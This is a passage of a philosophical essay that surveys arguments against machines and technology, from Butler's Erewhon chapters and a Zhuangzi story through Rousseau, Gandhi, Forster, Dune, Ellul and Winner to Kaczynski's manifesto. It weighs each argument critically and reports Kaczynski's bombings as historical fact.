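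Kerrigan's order of events matches the letter to Darwin, in which the fun comes first and the satire later. It fits less well with Butler's statement in the same letter that he had begun "without a particle of serious meaning". Either Butler was playing down an old interest in 1872 to reassure Darwin, or in 1880, when he had a biological theory to promote, he was making his early jokes look like steps towards it. His memory was also unreliable. He recalled that his second article on machines had followed the first within days or weeks, but two years separated them.

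That second article contained the theory that machines are limbs. In the 1901 preface Butler says this view led him to the theory of his book *Life and Habit* (1877), which he still believed to be "quite sound". If a machine is a limb made outside the body, he reasoned, then a limb may be a machine that the body made for itself. He then had to explain how an unborn child could make a limb without knowing how. He answered that heredity is a form of memory, so the child repeats what it did in the persons of its ancestors.

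The 1901 preface is therefore good evidence that thinking about machines led Butler to a theory of memory he called sound, but it is no evidence that he agreed with the professor, because he had reached that theory from the views of the professor's opponent. In his 1880 account, Butler says he believed more in the limb theory than in the argument of his first letter. He gave the limb theory only a couple of pages in *Erewhon*, partly because he had lost his copy of the article and partly because "there was more amusement in the other view".

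He mixed his jokes with his convictions, however. When he revised *Erewhon* in 1901, he gave an outline of the memory theory to a philosopher who argues that eating vegetables is as wrong as eating animals. While working out the theory, he had also reread Bishop Butler's essay on personal identity, published with the *Analogy*, and he used what he found there in earnest. An absurd conclusion in *Erewhon* can thus rest on a premise that its author held. The argument about machines has at least one such premise. By 1880 he was sure that "the distinction between the organic and inorganic is arbitrary", which is close to where the professor begins.

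A mixed reading fits this evidence best. Butler was joking about the remedy and never gave any sign of wanting it. He probably thought the forecast extravagant too, though he enjoyed making it convincing. But he was serious, or became serious, about the idea that no sharp line divides living things from machines.

### How readers have taken the chapters

Reviewers in 1872 disagreed about the novel as well as the machines. The first edition sold out in about three weeks, and Butler credited the book's success mainly to early praise in the *Pall Mall Gazette* and the *Spectator*. Other reviewers were puzzled. Kerrigan reports that the *Academy* and the *Athenaeum* complained that Butler reversed some English customs but not others, and that the *British Quarterly Review* found the effect disappointing "where it is not unintelligible".

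Butler's next books did not make his intentions clearer. In *The Fair Haven* (1873) he invented a dead author who quotes many arguments against the Resurrection while defending it, and the *Rock*, a church paper, praised the book as masterly. When he later assured readers of *Life and Habit* that he had been "in very serious earnest from the first page to the last", the *Athenaeum* suspected a hoax. His contemporaries could not tell from his manner when he was joking, so readers today should not be confident that they can.

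Scholars have continued to disagree. According to Literariness, a literary criticism website, early readers thought the novel was hostile to Darwin, while later critics credited Butler with predicting the future. The older view never quite disappeared. Hans-Peter Breuer and Daniel Howard, who edited a 1981 edition, thought that by applying evolution to machines Butler had at least seemed to show that Darwin's theory was more a metaphor than an explanation. Herbert Sussman considered whether the 1863 letter belonged with the anti-machine propaganda of its time. Basil Willey thought Butler was playing an intellectual game to see how high he could build "a card-castle of ideas before it toppled over".

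Writers on technology have mostly been more interested in Butler's forecast than in whether he meant it. In a 1951 talk, the mathematician Alan Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and that we should expect them to take control at some stage, as described in *Erewhon*. The historian Lewis Mumford, writing in 1970, thought that only the final call in Butler's letter to destroy all machines should be taken with a grain of salt. George Dyson borrowed the letter's title for his 1997 book on the evolution of machine intelligence. He said he was on the side of nature but suspected that nature was on the side of the machines.

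More recently, a writer at the technology blog Rough Type posted the whole letter, reasoning that predictions of servitude to artificial intelligence may have given it more resonance than ever. The podcast episode *Butler on Machines* calls the novel's treatment of machines an "eerie prophecy". None of these commentators proposes to destroy the machines. They keep Butler's forecast but drop his remedy, though he presented the two as a single argument.

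### Whether the argument works

If Butler meant every word of his letter to Darwin, he thought the professor's argument was bad, but he could have been wrong. Whether an argument is sound depends on its premises and reasoning, which are the same whether its author was serious, joking or undecided. Butler's sincerity is also an unreliable guide to whether he was right. He was serious about *Life and Habit*, but twentieth-century biologists rejected its claim that offspring inherit the habits their parents acquire. He also called machine rule absurd, but Turing later expected it.

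Butler told Darwin that the theory was obviously absurd but did not explain why, assuming that Darwin would agree. If the chapters are a reductio ad absurdum of reasoning by analogy, though, at least one of the professor's steps must fail. The weakest is his inference that engines may one day think because they burn fuel and regulate themselves. Plants also take in food and regulate themselves, but they do not reason. Such likenesses, however many, were no evidence in 1872 that machines would ever reason, and Butler was right to present the inference as a misuse of analogy.

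That objection does not apply to machines that do reason. People can test a present-day AI model's abilities directly by giving it a mathematics problem or a program to write, so this step of the argument no longer needs the analogy between a boiler and a stomach.

Someone might reply that solving problems is not the same as being conscious, but the professor's forecast does not depend on machines being conscious. A machine that planned better than its owners might take control of things they need without feeling anything. The professor does spend many pages on machine consciousness, and Atmore finds in the professor's book an early statement of "strong AI", the position that a suitable set of mechanical or electrical operations would have a mind. Atmore cites philosophers who reject this position because they think consciousness depends on the brain's physical processes but is something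 other than them, and the physicist Roger Penrose, who thinks no circuit could reproduce those processes.

Reasoning machines do not make the rest of the professor's argument sound. A machine can be good at solving problems without having any aims, so he still has to explain why machines would end up in charge. His best explanation, that rivalry pushes manufacturers to adopt each improvement, was never an analogy. The refusal to be surpassed is a feeling, and better machines neither support nor undermine it.

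Butler's case against the bishop, if that is what it was, is that the method that makes a future life look plausible makes the rule of the machines look just as plausible, and since machine rule is absurd, nobody should trust the method. This works only for readers who find machine rule absurd. If machines did come to rule, the bishop's method would have produced a true forecast. One success would not vindicate the method, because equally neat analogies support any number of false conclusions, but Butler would have needed a different example.

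Atmore takes the professor's passage about the potato in the cellar as a reductio, meant to discredit anyone who infers a conscious purpose from purposeful behaviour. He adds that the philosopher Daniel Dennett would willingly treat the potato as a system with a goal, since it has a problem to solve and solves it. Dennett's position does not require the potato to be aware of the problem, so he can accept much of what Butler meant as ridiculous.

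An argument based on evidence that machines reason, rather than on the analogy, also supports a narrower remedy. If the danger comes from machines that reason, there is no case for destroying the others. Frank Herbert's science-fiction novel *Dune* describes a past "Butlerian Jihad" against computers and thinking machines, a name that the Sci Phi Journal traces to Butler. Its chief commandment is "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind." The Erewhonians could have kept their railways, their watches and the washerwomen's mangle under that rule.

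## The argument that machines diminish the people who use them

Butler's professor worried about what machines might become. Other writers have objected even to machines that work as intended and stay under control, because they think using them makes people worse or less free. If they are right, a machine can be perfectly safe and still not be worth using. Their argument doesn't depend on predicting a catastrophe and requires little forecasting of any kind.

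People who make this argument disagree about what machines take away. Some worry about peace of mind or civic virtue, some about strong bodies and practical skill, and others about independence from whoever owns the machines. They disagree as much about the remedy. In a Chinese story, an old gardener refuses to use one lever, while in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, a galactic empire has outlawed computers.

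### The gardener and the well-sweep

The *Zhuangzi* is a Daoist classic whose oldest parts probably date from the fourth century BCE. One of its stories appears in the Chinese Text Project's *Heaven and Earth*, in James Legge's translation. Zigong, a disciple of Confucius, comes across an old man watering his vegetables. The man carries a jar of water from the well in his arms and pours it into channels he has dug. Zigong thinks this is a lot of work for a very small result. He recommends a well-sweep, a wooden lever with a heavy back end and a light front end, which would water a hundred plots in a day with little effort.

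The gardener already knows about the well-sweep but would be ashamed to use it. His teacher told him that clever devices always go with "subtle doings", and subtle doings with "a scheming mind". Such a mind loses its simplicity and becomes unsettled. The Dao, the natural way of things that Daoists try to follow, does not stay in an unsettled spirit.

Presumably he objects to the lever because he thinks that a man who gets used to weighing effort against results will start to weigh everything that way. He does not claim that it would put anyone out of work or harm the vegetables. But he doesn't explain how a lever would start this habit, and it is hard to see why a jar would not. He could reply that the weight on the lever does some of the work for him, while the jar only holds the water. But his channels save him work too, since without them he would have to carry water to every plant.

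The gardener gives up one device and doesn't ask anyone else to do the same. He only wants Zigong to go away and stop interrupting him.

Zigong is so shaken that he walks thirty *li* (several miles) before he recovers. He tells his disciples that he had learned from Confucius to seek great results from little strength, and that he now thinks the way of the sage is something else. When Confucius hears about the meeting, he says that the man only pretends to practise the arts of a primitive age, and that he regulates what is inside himself but neglects what is outside. He adds that a truly simple man could enjoy himself in the common ways of the world, and that Zigong would have reason to fear such a man. This criticism, which is lost when the gardener's speech is quoted alone, can be taken to mean that the gardener had little simplicity if a lever could spoil it.

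### Rousseau on the sciences and arts

In 1750 Jean-Jacques Rousseau won an essay prize from the Academy of Dijon, which had asked whether the restoration of the sciences and arts had helped to purify morals. In his *Discourse on the Sciences and the Arts*, he answered that people's souls had become corrupt as their sciences and arts advanced. He wrote mainly about scholarship, literature, painting and luxury, and said little about machines, but his account of how comforts corrupt people applies easily to machinery.

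Rousseau describes several ways in which the arts and sciences corrupt people. Learning and the arts "spread garlands of flowers over the iron chains" that weigh people down, making them love their servitude. Politeness teaches everyone to behave alike, so people find out who their friends are only in a crisis, when it is too late. Luxury and sedentary study leave soldiers too soft for forced marches and bad weather. Finally, societies reward talent instead of virtue, offering a thousand prizes for fine speeches and none for fine actions. As a result, he writes, "we no longer have citizens", although the nation has plenty of physicists, poets and painters.

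Rousseau's remark about flowers is the most ingenious of these and the hardest to test. If comfort makes people love their chains, their contentment is no evidence against him, and he can even count it in his favour. Butler argued the same way in his 1863 letter, where he treated people's willingness to keep machines as proof of their bondage.

Rousseau's evidence comes from history. Egypt, Greece, Rome, Constantinople and China were learned, and all of them were conquered or fell into vice, whereas the early Persians, the Scythians, the Germans and above all the Spartans were simple and strong. He says this pattern is as regular as the tides. But he chose the cases himself, and a military defeat does not show that the losers had bad morals. In his *Preface to “Narcissus, or the Lover of Himself”* (1752), written for an early comedy of his, Rousseau accepted that learning and vice might go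 together without one causing the other, but said he had also shown the link between them. In his view, a taste for letters grows out of idleness and the desire to stand out, and then strengthens both.

Rousseau's opponents claimed that he wanted to burn the libraries, close the universities and return to barbarism. He replied that he had never said or thought any of this. He argued that a people whose morals are still sound should keep the arts and sciences out, but that a people already corrupt should keep them, because they put good manners in the place of virtue and stop vices from turning into crimes. He compared such a people to a man who has ruined his health with medicine and now can't do without doctors. He also allowed that a few geniuses could study for the good of everyone else.

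Rousseau, then, did not recommend a reversal for the France of his day. He thought a people could not recover lost morals, just as a man could not recover lost honour, so destroying what had corrupted them would achieve nothing. Readers who missed this had some excuse, because in the *Discourse* he had the Roman general Fabricius return from the dead and tell his countrymen to tear down their amphitheatres and burn their paintings.

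### Whether Rousseau meant it, and Voltaire's reply

Some critics thought Rousseau could not be serious. Hulliung, in *Judging Jean-Jacques*, reports that the philosopher Denis Diderot, then Rousseau's best friend, privately thought the essay's position was a rhetorical strategy to win the contest, or at worst a passing fancy. According to Literary Hub's *When Rousseau Advocated for Book-Burning*, Diderot also spread the rumour that he had directed Rousseau while Rousseau was still hesitating. Diderot's account is less reliable because the rumour gave him some of the credit for a famous essay.

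Rousseau answered that when a man speaks seriously, people should assume he means it unless his words or actions show otherwise. When critics pointed out that he wrote music and comedies, he replied that he had written most of them before he changed his mind, and that falling short of his principles would show only that he behaved badly. In a later notice to the *Discourse*, he called the work "mediocre at best" and blamed it for many of his miseries, but he did not withdraw its conclusion. He also defended the position for years after winning the prize. The contest may have pushed him towards an extreme answer in 1750, but by 1752 he seems to have believed most of it.

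In 1755 Rousseau sent Voltaire his second Discourse, on the origin of inequality. In *On the Advantages of Civilisation and Literature, To J. J. Rousseau*, Voltaire thanks him for "your new book against the human species". He writes that reading it makes one long to go on all fours, but that he gave up the practice some sixty years ago and cannot resume it. As criticism, the joke is weak, because Rousseau had already denied that he wanted anyone to go back to a primitive life.

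Voltaire also argued that literature had done some harm, but very little compared with greed and pride, which he blamed for the great evils of history. He had himself suffered from libels, thefts and pirated editions, and he called these troubles pin-pricks. Petrarch and Boccaccio had caused none of Italy's wars, he argued, and "great crimes are always committed by great ignoramuses". That claim is as selective as Rousseau's praise of Sparta. It also leaves much of Rousseau's case unanswered, since Rousseau had mostly argued that learning made people soft, vain and insincere, and a society can have all these faults without committing great crimes.

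### Gandhi and the craze for machinery

Mohandas Gandhi wrote *Hind Swaraj* ("Indian Home Rule") in 1909, when he was a lawyer campaigning for the rights of Indians in South Africa. It is a dialogue between a doubtful Reader and an Editor who speaks for Gandhi. In the chapter *Machinery*, the Editor says machinery is the chief symbol of modern civilisation and "represents a great sin".

The Editor begins with poverty. Cloth from the mills of Manchester had nearly wiped out Indian handicrafts, and he blames Indians for wearing it. He thinks building mills in India would be worse than buying from Manchester, because imported cloth costs India only money, whereas factories would sap its "very moral being". He claims that the workers in the Bombay mills have become slaves. He expects an Indian Rockefeller to be no better than the American one, and thinks rich Indians support British rule because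 their interests depend on it.

An earlier passage in *Hind Swaraj or Indian Home Rule* describes what people think of as civilisation, a future in which they will press one button for their clothes, another for their newspaper and a third for a motor-car, and will not need their hands and feet.

Gandhi also thought that people could not pick out the good machines and leave the rest. His Editor compares machinery to a hole that may hold anything from one snake to a hundred. He says that where there is machinery there are large cities, and that the cities bring trams, railways and electric light.

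His programme is milder than this language suggests. The Editor asks mill-owners to build no more mills, to contract their business gradually and to put handlooms in thousands of homes. He does not ask them to close their existing mills, because established things are hard to do away with, which is why he calls never beginning them "supreme wisdom". Everyone else can stop buying machine-made goods such as matches, pins and glassware. He expects a few people to do this first and others to copy them.

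The Editor says he cannot recall one good point in connection with machinery. The Reader then asks whether it is a good point that a machine will print the Editor's words. The Editor replies that people sometimes use one poison to kill another. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it also concedes that the Reader has found a good point, because a poison that cures people is a medicine.

British officials worried about another part of the book, its call for passive resistance. They banned the book on 24 March 1910 after a report warned that this call could lead to strikes on the railways and in the postal and telegraph services, according to a note in the modern edition *Hind Swaraj and Other Writings*. Scholars still disagree about how literally to take the book's attack on technology. *Reaping as we Sow*, an essay on Gandhi's view of modernity, contrasts Esha Shah, who finds in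 it an impossible ideal that people must still pursue, with Douglas Allen, who reads it much more as metaphor.

Gandhi spent much of the next four decades explaining his views on machinery. *Man V. Machine* records that in 1921 he wrote that he would not weep if machinery disappeared, but that he had "no design upon machinery as such". In 1924 he told a questioner, G. Ramachandran, that he objected to the craze for machinery. He explained, in a passage included in *Gandhi on machinery (1919–47)*, a selection from his collected works, that people go on saving labour until thousands are out of work and starving in the streets, while a few ride on the backs of millions. He added that machines should not cause people's limbs to atrophy.

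If machines starve the poor by taking their work and enriching the owners, people could keep the machines and share the work and the proceeds. The Luddite croppers' complaint was close to this one about lost work, and in 1934 Gandhi put it in terms of India's population, saying that complicated machinery on a large scale had no place where there was unlimited manpower. But if machines atrophy the people who use them, sharing the machines more fairly will only weaken more people.

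In his 1924 conversation with Ramachandran, Gandhi exempted the Singer sewing machine from his objection to machinery. He said Singer had invented it out of love for his wife, to save her from tedious stitching. Ramachandran objected that making sewing machines would require a factory with ordinary power-driven machinery. In the *Dialogue Between G. Ramachandran and Gandhiji on Technology*, Gandhi replies that the state should own or control such factories. He had given up his comparison of machinery to a snake-hole, since he now thought people could accept one machine, and even the factory that made it, without accepting all the others. He also now blamed the motive behind a machine rather than the machine itself. "Replace greed by love and everything will come right," he says in *The place of machinery*, although a machine invented out of love could weaken people's limbs just as much.

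Gandhi's definition of a machine also changed. In 1919 he said that spinning-wheels and handlooms were "no doubt machines". In 1946 he defined a machine as an appliance that tends to displace human or animal labour instead of supplementing it, so a spinning-wheel that gives work to an idle peasant would no longer count as one.

When a correspondent asked him in 1936 whether he was against the machine age, Gandhi called this a caricature. It was a fair description of the Editor in *Hind Swaraj* (1909), though. Gandhi never disowned the book, and in a 1938 preface he said his conviction was deeper than ever. He seems to have kept condemning industrial civilisation as a whole while accepting more and more of its machines.

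### Forster's Machine

*The Machine Stops*, a story by the English novelist E. M. Forster (1909), imagines a future in which people live underground, each alone in a small six-sided room. Vashti, one of the two main characters, is "a swaddled lump of flesh" with a face as white as a fungus. She presses buttons to get food and music from a worldwide system known as the Machine. She lectures to audiences she never meets, and she is upset when her son Kuno, who lives on the other side of the world, asks her to visit him in person.

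Nobody in the story is poor, and the Machine serves everyone alike, so neither of Gandhi's economic complaints applies. But people have lost strength, touch and any wish to see things for themselves. Some of this comes from disuse, and the authorities make it worse by killing babies who look likely to grow up strong, since a strong person would be unhappy in a cell. Kuno trains his muscles by walking up and down outside his room. He climbs to the surface through an old ventilation shaft, but the Machine's repair apparatus drags him back.

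People lose understanding as well as muscle. Those who maintain the Machine get better at their own tasks but know less about each other's, until nobody understands the whole. When the music begins to sound wrong and the bath water begins to smell, people complain for a while and then get used to it. Eventually the Machine stops, and the people who depend on it die.

The collapse is the most famous part of the story, but the moral case would be stronger without it. A reader who doesn't mind Vashti's way of life could conclude that the Machine only needed spare parts and better engineers. Forster's objection to that life has to hold even while the Machine runs perfectly, and for that he relies on the reader's disgust at Vashti's white face and on Kuno's wish to see his mother without a screen between them. Butler's professor similarly relied on a feeling when he refused to let machines surpass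 humans, even if humans would live comfortably under them.

Forster does not tell his readers to give up any particular device. At the end of the story, exiles still live on the surface, and Kuno dies believing that humanity has learnt its lesson, although Vashti expects some fool to start the Machine again. Engelsberg Ideas' *Great Books* treats the relationship between mother and son as the heart of the story, and cites Forster's later remark that the only theme he found worthwhile was two people pulling each other into salvation. In *Nov. 1, 1909*, a teacher who has used the story in class finds its message a little heavy-handed but its world "eerily familiar" a century later.

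### The Butlerian Jihad

In *Dune* (1965) the danger comes from other people. The Butlerian Jihad, whose name has since become a political slogan, took place some ten thousand years before the novel opens. SlashFilm's *What Happened To The Thinking Machines In The Dune Universe* explains the revolt by citing the Reverend Mother Mohiam, who says that men once handed their thinking over to machines in the hope of becoming free, but that this only allowed "other men with machines to enslave them".

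On her account, people lose their freedom if they can no longer think without a machine and someone else controls it, even if the machine works perfectly and has no desires of its own. She also believes the revolt did people good, because it took away a crutch and forced human minds to develop. Schools in the novel train people called Mentats to do the calculations that computers once did. Forster claims that abilities atrophy when people rely on a machine, and here they grow back once the machine has gone.

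The survivors gave up only machines in the likeness of a human mind, and they still have spaceships, weapons and many other machines. However, they do not seem free. An emperor and noble houses rule them, slavery exists, and travel between the stars depends on a drug that comes from a single planet. If Herbert meant to recommend the Jihad, he did not hide these results. Banning thinking machines may have removed one means of domination, but it left many others.

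Herbert may not have meant the Jihad as a recommendation. *The Butlerian Jihad*, a page on a fan-written Fandom wiki, notes that he gives few details of it in his six novels and that it explains why no computers appear in them. Villar, in *Exploring the Butlerian Jihad*, similarly thinks that Herbert held technology back so that he could tell a more human story. This is plausible, because a writer who wants duels, prophecies and court intrigue in the far future has to explain why people don't use computers to plan for them.

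Herbert's own comments don't settle the question. In The Augustry's transcript *Frank Herbert 1969 Willis E. McNelly DUNE Tape Interview*, he traces the novel to an unwritten article on controlling sand dunes, so he did not start from computers. In The Augustry's *Frank Herbert Waldenbooks Tape Interview (with David Lynch)*, from the time of the 1984 film, he says that he never really left journalism and is writing about "the current scene" in metaphors. But there he is talking about politics, religion and ecology in general, and he does not mention the Jihad.

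Herbert returned to the subject in later books. In *God Emperor of Dune* (1981), a character says that the Jihad was aimed at a "machine-attitude" as much as at the machines. Herbert also co-wrote *Without Me You're Nothing*, a guide to buying and using home computers, which blames the way people use their tools and the beliefs they invest in them. He would hardly have written it if he had wanted to outlaw computers. He probably needed the ban for his plot and also took seriously the worry he used to explain it.

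### Kingsnorth's Machine

Paul Kingsnorth, an English novelist and environmentalist, restated the whole argument in *Against the Machine* (September 2025). Edgar, in *Book Review*, describes him as a man unafraid to change his mind, who joined the Romanian Orthodox Church in 2021. Kingsnorth uses "the Machine" to mean a whole way of life more than any device. In a passage quoted in Kirkus Reviews' *Against the Machine*, he tells readers that it is closing in on them and "polluting your skies and your woods and your past and your imagination".

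Penguin's summary of Kingsnorth's *Against the Machine* describes a long hollowing out of humanity from the first Industrial Revolution to artificial intelligence. A newspaper review, *‘Against the Machine’ should be discussed everywhere* (2025), approvingly quotes Kingsnorth's view that the causes of the West's upheavals are historical, technological and "ultimately spiritual". His argument goes further than Gandhi's in 1924, because nationalising factories would not address a spiritual cause.

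Even sympathetic reviewers had objections. Crisis Magazine's reviewer, in *Against the Machine?*, shares Kingsnorth's suspicion that AI is demonic, but complains that many of the book's claims compete with one another and that it often reads like a series of blog posts. Wainwright, in *Rerouting to find meaning*, admires the book and accepts that it gives no clear way out. She also notes that its stance is not new, and places Kingsnorth in a line of critics that includes Lewis Mumford, Wendell Berry and Simone Weil. The New Atlantis' *The Cassandra of 'The Machine'* opens with an Agatha Christie story in which Hercule Poirot fails to save a woman because her warning, though true, had seemed artificial to him.

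The argument can be right even if it is old and offers no remedy. A more serious problem is that it objects to so much. The gardener could refuse a lever, and Gandhi could name pins and glassware. But if the Machine includes car parks, cities, the decline of religion and artificial intelligence, it is hard to say what anyone would have to stop, or how they would know they had stopped it.

### What tools add, and who pays for simplicity

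All these writers have to answer the objection that tools also enlarge people. Butler's limb theorist thought tools made us human. Voltaire told Rousseau that letters comfort and refine the soul and "are serving you, sir, at the very moment you decry them". Gandhi used a printing press to spread his case against machinery to people he could never have met. Anyone who learns to play the piano or use a microscope becomes more capable because of a machine.

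The gardener could accept all of this. He knows that the lever would raise more water, but he refuses it because he cares more about something else. A critic would have to show that using a lever does not make people scheming, or that a watered garden is worth a little scheming. Neither the gardener nor Zigong offers evidence on either point, but most people know somebody who owns labour-saving devices and has a calm mind.

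The objection does more damage to the general claim that machines weaken their users, because whether a machine does so depends on what it leaves them to do. A spade still exercises the arms and a book gives its reader more to think about, while Vashti's buttons exercise nothing. The case against a particular machine is therefore partly factual, since one can find out which abilities people stop using when they adopt it and whether they miss them. A person who has lost the knack of carrying jars may reasonably not care.

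Voltaire also pointed to what people would lose by returning to a simpler life. He said he could not go to live among the native peoples of Canada because he was ill and would not find a doctor there like the one he had in Geneva. Those who praise the simple life often leave its hardest work to others. Rousseau admired the Spartans, whose citizens were free to train for war because a subject people, the helots, farmed the land for them. In Gandhi's story of the sewing machine, Singer's wife does the tedious stitching. In India, people treated as untouchable removed human waste by hand, and in 1946 a questioner asked Gandhi whether he would oppose flush toilets as a way of ending untouchability. He said he would welcome them wherever there was enough water and they brought no hardship to the poor.

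Rousseau was right that hypocrisy does not refute an argument, but it does affect how much a person's testimony is worth. Someone who has never carried water is a poor judge of whether carrying it is good for the soul. By that standard, the gardener is the best witness of them all, and a better one than Zigong, who praises him warmly afterwards but carries no water in the story.

The people who praise machines are not always the ones harmed by them. Gandhi claimed that the women in the Bombay mills had not been starving before the mills came and now worked in shocking conditions. McLendon argues in *Rousseau, Amour Propre, and Intellectual Celebrity* that Rousseau believed the glorification of intellectual talent demeaned peasants and workers, at a time when the philosophers of Paris hoped to become a new aristocracy. Rousseau complained that the people who gave France its bread were dying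 poor and despised in the countryside.

The claim that tools make people more capable also fails to answer Herbert's Reverend Mother, because a machine can strengthen its owner and leave everyone else weaker. The more the machine can do, the wider the gap between them may be. Gandhi made a similar point in 1945, when he warned that people would become slaves to those who controlled the big machinery, and gave the atom bomb as an example. But this is an argument about power, and abolishing the machine is only one possible response. People might instead break up its ownership, or put it under public control as Gandhi proposed for the sewing-machine factory.

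How far these arguments support a halt depends on whether people can refuse a machine on their own. If they can, as the gardener could, those who think a machine would make them worse have a good reason to avoid it but no obvious reason to stop their neighbours from using it. Gandhi's snake-hole suggests that refusal gets harder as machines accumulate, because even someone who never rides a tram has to live in a city built for people who do.

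## The argument that the technological system cannot be reformed

Supporters of this argument hold that modern technologies depend on one another so closely, and people adopt each new one so readily, that the whole system now develops without anyone steering it. If they are right, a society cannot keep its hospitals and give up its surveillance cameras, but has to accept the whole system or get rid of it. Gandhi's early view that people cannot accept one machine without the rest was similar but narrower.

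Jacques Ellul, the French sociologist who did most to develop this theory, never asked anyone to destroy a machine. Ted Kaczynski, an American mathematician who had read Ellul closely, drew the opposite conclusion from the theory and sent bombs through the post.

### Ellul on technique

The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* traces most of the writing of Jacques Ellul, a professor of law, to two commitments he formed as a young man, to Marx and to Protestant Christianity. In *The Technological Society* (1954), Ellul defines technique as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field of human activity. This includes machines, but also court procedure, military organisation and political campaigning wherever people run them by calculation. The International Jacques Ellul Society's *Ellul and Technique* gives the book's French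 title as "Technique, the Stake of the Century" and stresses that technique is not the same as technology.

Ellul believes that people could refuse a technique until about the eighteenth century. Methods were local and spread slowly, and efficiency was only one of several reasons for choosing between them. A Roman could leave the empire's technical life and live as a hermit, and the law could do little if he avoided military service. Ellul credits the Greeks with deliberately limiting their techniques as an exercise in self-control.

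He calls what has replaced this freedom "automatism". Once specialists have measured the competing methods, he says, the most efficient one wins, and people have no more choice about it than about whether four is greater than three. The person who seems to be choosing is only "a device for recording effects and results". Technical methods also drive out non-technical ones. For example, politics depended on personal gifts until Lenin worked out a method that let even a mediocre politician get good average results at less expense. Ellul lists four further features of modern technique, which he calls self-augmentation, monism, universalism and autonomy. Roughly, technique grows by building on itself, forms a single whole, spreads everywhere and is not subject to any outside standard.

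The process Ellul describes requires only that people judge everything by its yield, although he often writes as if technique were a person with plans. Butler's professor similarly said that a manufacturer who keeps his old machines will be ruined. Ellul's argument also covers Soviet officials, who had no commercial rivals but treated technical progress as the goal of all their efforts.

The comparison with three and four works only if people agree on what to measure. Ellul mentions industrialists who broke up their largest plants after years of concentrating production in them, and others who accepted lower output per worker in return for steadier output. He argues that they had found the old method less efficient from another point of view. But if giving up an efficient method always counts as efficiency of some other kind, no decision could be evidence against his claim.

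Ellul's discussion of capitalism is easier to test. He reports that firms bought the patents of new machines to keep the machines out of use, and that in 1933 buyers acquired the machines of England's largest glass factory and destroyed them. These look like cases of people blocking technical progress because it was unprofitable. Ellul treats them as confirmation of his view, since he expects automatism to destroy capitalism for resisting it, but capitalism has survived the seventy years since he wrote.

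### Why Ellul proposed no programme

Ellul says he deliberately left out solutions. He could see no "breach in the system of technical necessity", so anything he proposed would be fanciful, and readers might mistake it for a real way out. He compares himself to a doctor who has to study a disease before treating it.

He denies that this makes him a fatalist, since his forecast holds only if people do nothing but adapt. He names three events that could prove him wrong: a general war that destroyed technological society, an intervention by God, or a growing number of people who recognised the threat to their freedom and decided to change course. He leaves these out of his analysis because sociologists cannot predict them. He wants each person to look for ways to resist at work, in the family and in religious life.

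In his introduction, Ellul's translator, John Wilkinson, suggests a further reason. If only a massive intervention could change technology's course, he asks, how could anyone be sure that it would not be another technical scheme? People who set out to destroy the system would need planning, discipline and propaganda, all of which are techniques in Ellul's sense.

Ellul did not soften his opposition with age. In a 1988 passage in Autonomies' *Jacques Ellul* (2023), he extends conscientious objection from military service to "all the demands and obligations imposed by our society". But Mosaic's *The Unabomber, Technology, Nihilism, and a World without Moral Order* (2023) reports that he never became an anti-technology radical. His advice to individuals is modest by his own account, since he believes one person's acts do not at present influence social, political or economic mechanisms. Someone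 who refuses may stay free, but the system will continue unless a great many others also refuse.

### Mumford's megamachine and Winner's experiment

Lewis Mumford, the historian who admired Butler's forecast, dates the system's origin much earlier. In the two volumes of *The Myth of the Machine* (1967 and 1970), he argues that the first great machine was made of people. The kings of ancient Egypt organised labourers, overseers and scribes into a body that could build pyramids with very simple tools. Mumford calls such an organisation a megamachine and thinks modern states rebuilt it with armies, corporations, scientists and computers.

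If Mumford is right, smashing engines would not end the system, because the system existed before engines did. He thinks it survives largely because people believe it is irresistible and good for them, so they could begin to leave it by giving up that belief. Langdon Winner, in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), finds Mumford's proposal to return to small-scale crafts unconvincing because the world that gave those crafts their meaning is gone. He also points to the counterculture of the late 1960s, whose members changed their clothes, music and drugs but not the systems they lived by.

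Winner, an American political theorist, agrees that technical systems govern people's lives, and describes them as a kind of legislation that nobody debated. But he thinks this results from inattention and is not inevitable, because people do not know what their systems do for them or to them. He suggests taking some of these systems apart to find out, which he calls "epistemological Luddism", meaning Luddism as a way of gaining knowledge.

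A group might agree, for instance, to give up the car, the telephone or television for a time. Its members would record their discomforts and new habits as data, as a doctor observes an addict in withdrawal, and then decide whether to reconnect the device and on what terms. People who want to reform a school or a factory could disconnect an important link in its organisation and study the confusion that followed. In Winner's favourite experiment, people would stop repairing technical systems as they fail. He rejects using sledgehammers or doing anything that would endanger life or safety.

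This plan would produce evidence, which Ellul and Mumford do not offer. But a family that gives up its telephone for a month learns only what it is like to live without one while everyone else keeps theirs, not how a town would arrange its affairs after ten years without telephones. The safety rule also excludes the systems that people depend on most, such as water, electricity and hospitals. Winner lists water supplies, power and sewers among the systems that cities expand at great expense to keep order, and it is hard to see how a city could let its sewers fail without endangering anyone.

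### Kaczynski's case for revolution

Between 1978 and 1995, Ted Kaczynski killed three people with bombs and injured 23 others. The dead were the owner of a computer shop, an advertising executive and the head of a timber-industry association. In 1995 he threatened to kill more people unless newspapers printed his 35,000-word essay, *Industrial Society and Its Future*. *The Washington Post* published it that September and split the cost with *The New York Times*. In the essay, he wrote that he had killed people to get his message before the public.

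Kaczynski also had personal motives. Fleming (2024), in *Searching for Ecoterrorism*, studied his surviving journals and letters in two American archives, and quotes a 1971 entry in which Kaczynski called his motive "simply personal revenge". But in the same entry he wrote that he wanted revenge on the "whole scientific and bureaucratic establishment" for what was happening to freedom. Fleming concludes that the personal and political motives are compatible, and finds little evidence that Kaczynski was delusional. Kaczynski's brother recognised the essay and told the authorities. Kaczynski received a life sentence and died in prison in 2023.

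In *The Unabomber's Ethics*, Moen (2018) thinks philosophers should answer such ideas because those ideas have motivated deadly violence and might do so again if nobody points out the bad reasoning.

Kaczynski begins by arguing that people need goals that take effort, and need to reach a reasonable number of them. He calls this need the "power process". Early peoples met it by finding food and shelter. Industrial society makes survival easy, so people turn to "surrogate activities" such as sport, hobbies, scientific research and political activism, which he thinks do not fully meet the need. They also have to suppress anger and other natural impulses for the sake of large organisations. He blames these conditions for much modern depression, anxiety and addiction.

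Next he argues that nobody can keep the good technologies and drop the bad ones. His main example is medicine, which depends on progress in chemistry, physics, biology and computing, and on costly equipment that only a rich industrial society can make. He adds that successfully treating an inherited disease lets its genes spread, so people will eventually turn to genetic engineering.

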